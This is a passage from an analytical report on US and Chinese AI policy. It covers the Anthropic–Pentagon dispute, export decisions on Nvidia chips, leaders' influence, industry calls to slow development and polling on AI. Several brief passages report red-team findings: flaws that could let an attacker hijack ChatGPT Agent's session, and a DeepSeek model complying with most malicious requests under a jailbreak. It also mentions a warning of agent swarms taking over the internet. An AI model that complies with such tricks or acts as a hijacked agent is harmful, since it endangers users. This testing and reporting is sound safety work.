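On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. A permanent injunction blocks the designation under the older law, but the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors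 to keep treating it as binding.

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Other parts of the government kept working with the company. The NSA reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, in April. In September the Pentagon reaffirmed its blacklist of Anthropic after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026).

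OpenAI's terms make the dispute more puzzling, because the company said in July that its Pentagon contracts also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. However, in the wording OpenAI published when it signed its deal in February, the limit on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Anthropic wanted limits that would remain even if the law or policy changed. If that is the real difference, Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing more about who could change the rules later than about what the military would do with AI now.

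### What outsiders know about China's military

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, factories and research between civilian organisations and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and since 2017 he has headed a Party commission that oversees it. American officials often cite the policy as a reason to treat any Chinese technology company as a potential military supplier. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law also requires companies and citizens to support intelligence work.

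The People's Liberation Army (PLA) still has to buy most of its technology through tenders and contracts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that had won more than one contract, about three-quarters were outside the traditional state defence sector. This suggests that military-civil fusion has opened the market to newer companies, but not that Beijing can take what it wants from all of them.

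The PLA may not need a contract to use language models. In 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. In 2024 researchers with links to the PLA had described a military chatbot based on Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Developers of open-weight models can set the same limits on use as Anthropic, but they have no contract to cancel if a user ignores them.

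All this evidence is thin. Secret purchases do not appear in public notices, and a notice does not show whether the equipment arrived or worked. Much of the analysis also comes from American institutions that study China as a military rival. The notices support the claim that the PLA wants AI for many purposes and buys it from many suppliers. They do not show how good its systems are, or whether its contracts reflect Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control. No Chinese developer is known to have publicly fought the PLA over contract terms. The companies could agree with the PLA or be afraid to object.

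### Do security agencies make AI less safe?

Critics say security agencies speed up AI development at the expense of safety. The Anthropic dispute supports the claim about safety. Hegseth promised in his January memorandum to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic kept its limits and lost its contracts, which other developers will have noticed.

The evidence that agencies speed up development is weaker. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, while its stock market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The agreement was worth about a quarter of 1% of the amount raised. Their dispute was also about how the military could use a finished model, and nobody has shown that it made any company train its next one faster. Companies' talk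 of a race with China may do more to speed up development.

Defenders reply that agencies bring knowledge and caution that companies lack. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, because a company without access to classified information cannot judge which answers would help someone build one. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a filter for dangerous nuclear questions that it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. The Pentagon has also required since 2012 that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", although it does not ban such weapons.

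Government testers have also found flaws in AI systems. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another trick to take control of the agent's session, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day. In September 2025 CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

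Companies cooperate with CAISI voluntarily, and its priorities have changed with the administration. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration took "safety" out of its name and told it to concentrate on foreign models and on demonstrable security risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. These are serious dangers, but the list leaves out what a government might do to its own citizens. Cooperation can also end suddenly. After Trump's order in February 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders.

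Both sides therefore have evidence, but about different kinds of safety. Security agencies have helped to protect AI models against thieves, hackers and would-be terrorists, but under Hegseth the Pentagon has weakened limits on what the state may do with those models.

### Should the state run the whole project?

Some people want the government to go further and run frontier AI development itself. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed that the government do this through contracts with private companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could keep superintelligence safe from Chinese spies. A single project could have military-grade security, and its managers could slow down without worrying that an American competitor would overtake them.

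It could also pool chips, though the gain in speed is smaller than it sounds. Suppose five equal companies combined all their computing power. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used for the largest training runs grew four to five times a year until 2024. At 4.5 times a year, pooling would bring forward the largest possible run by

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 4.5} \approx 1.1 \text{ years}$$

That assumes the companies' chips could work together and that nobody needed them to serve customers. The value of a one-year lead depends on whether a lead that short could be decisive.

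Opponents fear that a national crash programme would prompt China to start its own. They also worry that it would concentrate power in the government. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth because it was a private company with other customers and access to the courts. If the government owned the only frontier laboratory, officials who wanted to remove a limit would employ anyone there who might object.

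A secret project would also have to exclude some of the best people in the field. In MacroPolo's 2022 count, 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Many of those who studied in China could not easily get a security clearance, and some might go back there if they were excluded. The government could avoid much of this by requiring private companies to protect their model weights to a high standard and paying part of the cost. But the companies would still be competing with each other, so this would do much less than a secret project to let them slow down.

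## How much do individual leaders matter?

Donald Trump shares Joe Biden's aim of staying ahead of China, but Trump's personal choices have changed which chips American companies may sell there and how closely Washington regulates AI developers. Xi Jinping probably has more freedom to set policy than either American president, but outsiders know very little about how he uses it.

### Would someone else have done the same?

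Political scientists ask whether another person in the same office, under the same pressures, would have decided differently. Fred Greenstein called this "actor dispensability" in his 1969 book *Personality and Politics*. If almost anyone would have made the same choice, the leader's character explains little of the decision.

Researchers can't observe how the same events would have unfolded under a different leader, so Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office of illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to policy. Their 2005 study of 57 deaths found that economic growth tended to change afterwards in autocracies but not in democracies. This suggests leaders matter more where fewer institutions restrain them, although economic growth is very different from chip policy.

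In *Leaders at War* (2011), Elizabeth Saunders found that the beliefs presidents formed before taking office shaped how they intervened abroad. John F. Kennedy thought threats came from how other countries were governed, so he tried to reform South Vietnam's institutions, while Lyndon Johnson concentrated on defeating the enemy.

A leader's military experience also matters. Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis found in *Why Leaders Fight* (2015) that leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were especially likely to start military disputes. Xi fits that description, since he worked in uniform as a secretary to a senior defence official from 1979 to 1982. Trump never served. The finding is an average over many leaders, though, so it doesn't reliably predict how either man will act.

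Saunders examined the role of advisers in a 2017 article on the two American wars against Iraq. Several of the same people advised both Presidents Bush, but the elder Bush knew far more about foreign policy and supervised them more closely. She concluded that experienced advisers do not make up for an inexperienced president.

Robert Jervis found in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to see other governments as more centralised and better coordinated than they really are. Leaders can then mistake a quarrel between two ministries in another government for a plan.

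### How Trump came to allow the H200

The decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China is the best documented, because American officials leaked much of the argument. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had won permission to sell the weaker H20 in July 2025 after months of lobbying. He next asked to sell Blackwell chips, the company's newest generation, and Trump planned to raise the request with Xi at their meeting in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

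Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned that Nvidia's proposed AI chip sales to China would strengthen China's AI and threaten US national security, according to *Trump officials block Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also objected. Faced with what a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint called "nearly unified opposition", Trump left the subject out of the meeting.

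Less than six weeks later, Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China. On 24 November, Lutnick said Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would make the final decision himself (Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025)). Huang met Trump on 3 December. On 8 December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip in exchange for a 25% surcharge, and that Xi had responded favourably.

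The official explanation for allowing Nvidia's H200 sales to China was competition from Huawei. Trump had concluded that the sales carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems, a person familiar with the deliberations said in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered options from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei. They had also come to believe that Huawei could make millions of AI processors in 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*. Earlier forecasts had been a few hundred thousand.

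Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system cannot fully explain Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China. Huawei had unveiled it in April 2025, so Trump's advisers knew about it when they opposed the Blackwell sales in October. Bloomberg's source may also have wanted the decision to look like a security judgement. By December Huang was asking for less, since the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, and Trump had the truce over rare earths to protect. American officials expected Trump and Xi to meet four times in 2026, according to TTNews' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*.

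Raising money for the government was probably a minor consideration. A 25% surcharge on the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026 would come to $600 million, which is very little in a federal budget of trillions.

Another president would probably have refused to let these chips into China. Biden's officials faced the same lobbying and kept chips of this class out. Ryan Hass, a former American diplomat at the Brookings Institution, called Trump's decision "unconscionable" for anyone who measures dominance by AI superiority, and thought Trump cared more about business opportunities and avoiding conflict. Trump has talked about foreign policy in terms of good and bad deals since the 1980s, so the decision fits Saunders's finding about early beliefs. The best counterargument is that China's rare-earth controls had stopped some American factories,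 and any president would have had to offer something in return, but a president could have offered something other than chips.

Trump's advisers still limited what he did, and Blackwell chips stayed banned. Beijing limited the effect further by turning away most H200s. Within days David Sacks, who had supported the sales, complained that China had figured out the strategy and was "rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). Jervis warned about this kind of interpretation, which treats Beijing's decision as a response to US strategy. Beijing had been protecting its own chip makers for years and did not need to figure out the US strategy to keep doing so.

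### The companies ask to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that within six to 12 months AI could become capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. He wrote that slowing down might give researchers "an extra year or two" to make models safer before they reached critical capabilities (Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*). Under his plan, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors did, but the other steps needed coordination across the industry and among governments, including authoritarian ones.

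Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too. He also said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until 2027 while it concentrated on safety. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, said Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg was less convinced. He suggested the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

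Vice President JD Vance said it felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse" when so many frontier companies begged for regulation, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. His suspicion is reasonable, because rules that cost a large company little can keep small competitors out. But postponing a share sale is expensive, which makes it less likely that a company doing so is trying to mislead people. Anthropic, by contrast, went ahead with its own listing in November.

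The heads of AI companies sometimes make choices that others in their position would not. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, the same month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned one down. The comparison is imperfect because many of Anthropic's staff had joined because of its caution and might have revolted if he had given in.

Any head of Nvidia would have lobbied to sell to China, which provided 13% of the company's revenue in 2024, but Jensen Huang's personal contribution was his access to Trump. He joined the president's trip to China in May 2026, and in August he took a call from Trump on stage, on speakerphone. "I'm with you all the way," Trump told him and the audience, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia live updates* (2026).

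Huang's resignation on 12 November is therefore a small natural experiment. Within a week, the administration had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. His absence may have made the rule easier to issue, but the Treasury and the National Security Council almost certainly began writing it before he resigned. Policy on the H200 did not change. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that he expected no change to Nvidia's export rules, and that China was ordering few H200s anyway (Mint).

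### Trump's answer

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to Scribner (2026), *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, this was his third objection to safety rules in three days. He claimed that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, but he named no specific powers. He also blamed opposition to AI and data centres on a conspiracy that he said pleased only China.

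Apart from the insults, Trump argues that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage and that law enforcement can already deal with people who misuse AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). Most presidents would share the first argument, and it is hard to imagine one ordering American companies to stop while Chinese ones continued. The second argument is more particular to Trump. Biden had made developers report the results of their safety tests, and a different president could have required outside evaluations without stopping any training.

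Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. It commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and behaviour, including checks that it does not hack other systems
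- an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The outside auditor resembles what Amodei had asked for, but companies are to "partner with" one, which appears to let them choose their own. Nothing in the four layers limits how fast they may train the next model. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The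 signatories did concede that turning the commitments into law later might make sense.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in technology. He said Trump had insisted that the group ensure American primacy, and that "the risk of not being first is high". Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic (KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

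On whether to pause AI development, Trump seems to choose advisers who already agree with him more than he lets advisers shape his policy. Clayton had already argued publicly against a pause when Trump chose him. Sacks, who held the informal title of AI czar before Clayton, had come to support a slowdown and told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks still advises Trump, but Trump did not change his position when Sacks did.

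### Power brokers

Some researchers think the people around presidents matter more than presidents do. *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, describes technology executives and investors as "power brokers". One of the co-authors set out the argument in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, writing that two networks used the story of a race with China to promote opposite policies.

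The network around Biden believed that AGI might come soon and that the first country to build it would dominate. Officials with ties to a few research institutes therefore made chips the chokepoint. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded two of those institutes and had close links to Anthropic. The network around Trump has ties to Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Peter Thiel. Several of its members doubt that AGI is near and define winning as getting the world to run on American technology.

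The best evidence for this argument is how freely companies have used the claim that China is close behind. In 2017, when OpenAI was a small laboratory, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Google and Anthropic used similar language. It was harder for Amodei to win support for slowing down because the industry, including his own company, had spent years telling Washington that China was close behind.

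Past jobs and donations prove access, but influence is harder to show. Six technology companies gave $1 million each to Trump's inauguration fund, about 2.5% of the $239 million it raised. Nvidia got the policy it wanted on the H20 and H200 chips, but not on Blackwell chips or remote access. Executives seem to succeed mainly when they give a president a reason to do something he already wants to do. As its author discloses, Transformer also has an interest in the subject because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

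### From Biden to Trump

The change of president in January 2025 is the closest thing to an experiment on American policy as a whole, and the main goal stayed the same. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two Axios reporters who wrote that month that every background conversation with Biden's top officials "came back to China". Trump kept the bans on Nvidia's best chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines.

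The policy of restricting China's access to technology is older than the Biden and Trump administrations' AI plans. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces it from restrictions on individual Chinese firms to controls on whole classes of chips and equipment. The early restrictions, including the 2019 blacklisting of Huawei, date from Trump's first term, so he and Biden each built on the other's work. Federal agencies must also still appoint a chief AI officer, as Biden required, according to FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump*.

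The means changed a great deal under Trump, who cancelled the duty to report safety tests, licensed chips that Biden had withheld and set out to export American AI as widely as possible. Phenomenal World (2025) explains even these changes structurally, arguing that American technology companies had reached the limit of what they could earn behind hardware controls and were looking abroad. Commercial pressure surely helped, but Nvidia wanted its Chinese customers back under Biden too, and got much less. Rivalry with China, which explains why both presidents wanted to stay ahead, does not explain why only Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 there.

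### What outsiders know about Xi

China offers no such comparison, because Xi has led the Communist Party since 2012, and modern AI has developed almost entirely during his tenure. The best public evidence of his views comes from the Politburo's study sessions, at which an expert lectures the leadership and Xi then gives a speech. State media publish a summary.

The Politburo held sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. At the first, Xi called AI a strategic technology and said it should be safe, reliable and controllable. At the second, he stressed self-reliance and practical uses, and said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. The message was fairly consistent over six and a half years. But the published summaries are instructions to officials, and they leave out any disagreement that preceded them.

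Xi's statements on human control have also been consistent. In November 2024 he agreed with Biden that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting two years later, Bessent said that Xi and Trump had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included this. Xi's position has at least lasted from one American president to the next, which suggests that it was more than a courtesy to one of them.

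Trump is a less reliable source on what Xi thinks. Mint reported that when Trump claimed Xi liked the name "super intelligence", China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

The Party's power over companies is much better documented. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from selling shares in what would have been the world's largest stock market listing. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had made the decision personally. State funds have since taken 1% stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a seat on the unit's board. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and other executives to a televised meeting, which the business world took as a sign of forgiveness.

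Amodei could publish an essay against the president's policy and sue the defense secretary. A Chinese executive who thought the government was moving too fast would have to say so in private, if at all. Xi therefore faces less open resistance from companies than Trump does, and Jones and Olken's results suggest that replacing Xi could change more than replacing Trump. Some Chinese policies would probably outlast Xi, such as the promotion of home-grown technology, which was already in the government's 2006 science plan under Hu Jintao.

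Little is publicly known about how Beijing decided to turn away the H200. Four days after the Busan meeting, Americans could read which of Trump's advisers had opposed the Blackwell sales, but a year after the H200 announcement, no reliable public account identifies any Chinese official who argued for or against letting the chips in, or establishes whether Xi made the decision himself. The regulators, the planners and the companies that wanted the chips may have disagreed as sharply as Rubio and Huang did.

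## What does the public want, and does it change policy?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules, and most do not want a data centre near their home. In the November 2026 midterms, voters opposed data centres almost everywhere the question was on the ballot. Public opinion has had much less effect on policy towards China, partly because the two parties offer voters similar positions.

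### What Americans tell pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, so people cannot sign themselves up. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, while a quarter were satisfied with the pace. The share who said it was too quick was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

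The same people rated a list of aims for the government. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Only about half rated technological innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China, which came lowest of the six aims in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

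In October ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed more than 2,500 adults, also from a randomly recruited panel. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Asked about their own lives, 50% said AI was good for them and 49% said it was bad. About two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, including 76% of Democrats and roughly half of Republicans, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

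The Politico Poll ran from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 adults online. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 48% of them wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. Trump's 2024 voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% against. Voters on the left favoured a pause by 58% to 28%.

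### How the wording changes the answer

Between a third and three-quarters of Americans fear that AI will wipe out humanity, depending on how the pollster asks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". In the Politico Poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the ABC poll, only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. These results are compatible because someone who puts the chance at one in 20 might well be concerned and call the risk moderate, but would probably not call it high.

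Far more people in the ABC poll saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers (73%) or eliminate many jobs (65%) than saw a high risk of extinction. Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to see a high risk of extinction, but majorities in both parties saw a high risk to jobs. A candidate seeking votes from both parties therefore has good reason to talk about jobs rather than extinction.

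Mentioning China changes voters' answers less than politicians' rhetoric might suggest. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll preferred a careful approach to AI over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Between 14 and 18 October 2026, CNBC gave 1,000 registered voters a harder choice. According to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*, 52% wanted to pause advanced AI until Congress adopted safety rules, while 32% wanted to continue so as not to fall behind China.

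Both questions gave China as the reason to go fast, so China alone cannot explain why caution was so much more popular in the first. A more likely explanation is that being "careful" has no obvious downside, while a pause means stopping work. The Quinnipiac results fit this explanation: 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, but only 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47% preferred to slow down.

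Competition with China matters more to Republicans than to other voters. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents to the Politico Poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. In CNBC's poll, supporters of Trump's MAGA movement chose continued development by 55% to 27%, while voters as a whole took the opposite view. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI.

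Gallup got a much higher figure, 79%, when it asked whether it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In the same survey, at least 79% of each party's supporters also favoured keeping rules for safety and data security, so most people evidently want both. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters had to choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. Change Research works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, but its result agrees with those of Fox and CNBC.

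None of these comparisons isolates the effect of mentioning China, because the polls also differ in their dates, samples and answer options. A pollster could measure that effect by asking two random halves of a sample the same question and naming China in only one version. Pew Research Center found that Americans are three times as likely to say China is ahead in AI as to say the United States is, although American models lead in most tests. This mistaken belief should make people more eager to race, which makes the majorities for caution more impressive.

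Polls by advocacy groups need more care because the sponsor chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the answers. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative it offered. The Future of Life Institute (2025), another campaign group, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven, well above the 48% and 52% in the Politico and CNBC polls. The phrase "until safety is proven" probably raised support by making continued development sound reckless. The advocacy groups' polls are right about the direction of public opinion but probably overstate the level of support.

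### Opinion in Europe, China and elsewhere

Americans were among the most worried about AI in a spring 2025 Pew survey of adults in 25 countries. In the United States, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 34% in the median country and 16% in South Korea. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

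Most Europeans think AI is useful and also want rules for it. In a European Commission survey published in February 2025, about 70% agreed that robots and AI increase productivity at work, and 84% said AI needed careful management to protect workers' privacy and keep decisions transparent.

Chinese respondents are far more positive about AI. In 2024 Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. But Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and wealthy than the population. Foreign pollsters also need a licensed local partner and official approval for many surveys, so they have reason to leave out sensitive questions. And the government has promoted AI as a national priority for years, so it is safer for respondents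 to answer positively.

Researchers can estimate how much people hide by using a list experiment. They show half of a random sample three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals which ones. The share who agree with the sensitive statement is then

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y}_4 - \bar{y}_3$$

where the two terms are the average counts for the longer and the shorter list. If the averages were 2.1 and 1.5, about 60% would agree with the sensitive statement. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China in a study published in 2024. More than 90% of people supported the Communist Party when the researchers asked directly, but only 50 to 70% did so in the list experiments.

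Opinions about AI products are much less dangerous to express than opinions about the Party, so Ipsos' 83% is probably less inflated than the results of polls about the Party. But it measures attitudes to AI products, while the American polls measure views on the pace of AI development. A person can like a translation app and still think her government should slow down. Almost nothing is known about whether Chinese people want a slower race.

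Public anger can change Chinese policy on AI even without elections. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery companies' algorithms set such short deadlines that riders ran red lights to meet them. The article spread widely online. In July 2021 regulators told the companies to relax the deadlines, and rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022 included protections for workers. But this was a domestic complaint about private companies, and the leadership could satisfy it without weakening its position against the United States.

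### How opinion can reach policy

Elections are the most obvious way for the public to influence policy, but voters may change what politicians do or only who holds office. David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler tested this in a 2004 study of very close US House races, in which luck largely decided the winner. A party that narrowly wins a seat is much more likely to win it next time. If politicians adapted to electoral pressure, that change in the odds should have led both parties' candidates to change their positions, but they barely did. Voters affected policy mainly by replacing one representative with another, which changes policy only if the two candidates disagree.

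Parties may also change position before anyone votes. In another 2004 study, James Adams and three colleagues examined parties in eight West European countries from the 1970s to the 1990s. Parties changed their programmes when public opinion was clearly moving away from them, but a bad result at the last election made no detectable difference.

Voters can also take their views from politicians they trust. In an experiment published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some respondents that Trump supported a conservative policy and others that he supported a liberal one on the same subject, as he often had at different times. Many Republicans followed him in either direction. If people's views on AI also come from party leaders, polls partly measure what those leaders have been saying.

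Audience costs are the penalty a leader faces at home for publicly threatening another country and then backing down. James Fearon argued in 1994 that these costs make threats more believable, because a leader who would suffer for bluffing is less likely to bluff. Michael Tomz tested the idea in 2007 by giving Americans a fictional story in which one country invades another. The president stayed out in one version, and in the other he threatened to send troops but then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, even though the invaded country got no help in either case.

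China's leaders face no voters, but they worry about nationalist protests, which they can often allow or prevent. Jessica Chen Weiss pointed out in a 2013 article that the government let students protest after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but stopped them after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Because the government has some choice about whether protests happen, foreigners find it hard to judge Chinese audience costs.

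### What happened in November

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, with candidates whose platforms included hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Yet a New York Times/Siena poll in October had found that fewer than 1% of voters considered AI and data centres the most important issue, and Gallup had ranked the subject tenth of 11. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, cites both polls. The results are compatible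 because NBC's question let voters call several issues major factors without ranking them against each other.

In several states, voters who called AI and data centres an important factor in their vote were more likely to choose Democrats. That doesn't prove the issue won votes, because people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat had heard that candidate attack data centres for months and may have repeated the argument to the pollster as a reason.

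The ballot measures are better evidence because they put the issue to voters as a separate question. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports a tally of 41 local measures in ten states. Voters sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra review of industrial projects. Other trackers use different definitions. For example, WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) cites a count of 47 measures, of which 44 went against data centres and one went in favour, while two results were pending.

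Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (WVXU, 2026) reports that Sunbury banned large data centres with 79% of the vote and Perry restricted them with 87%. In Piqua, voters banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta.

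These towns are not a random sample, because opponents had to organise to get the question on the ballot and would have done so first where a project was unpopular. But Piqua and Upper Sandusky, which passed a ban with nearly 77%, are in counties that Trump won easily in 2024. National polls also show opposition. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

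### Did voters punish the "AI boosters"?

Newsweek made the boldest claim about the midterms, concluding that the keenest supporters of AI were the most likely to lose. It had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported the day after the election that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost, or 87%, were boosters.

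That conclusion needs one more number, the share of boosters among all House Republicans who ran. Call it *b*. A booster's chance of losing, divided by that of other Republicans, is

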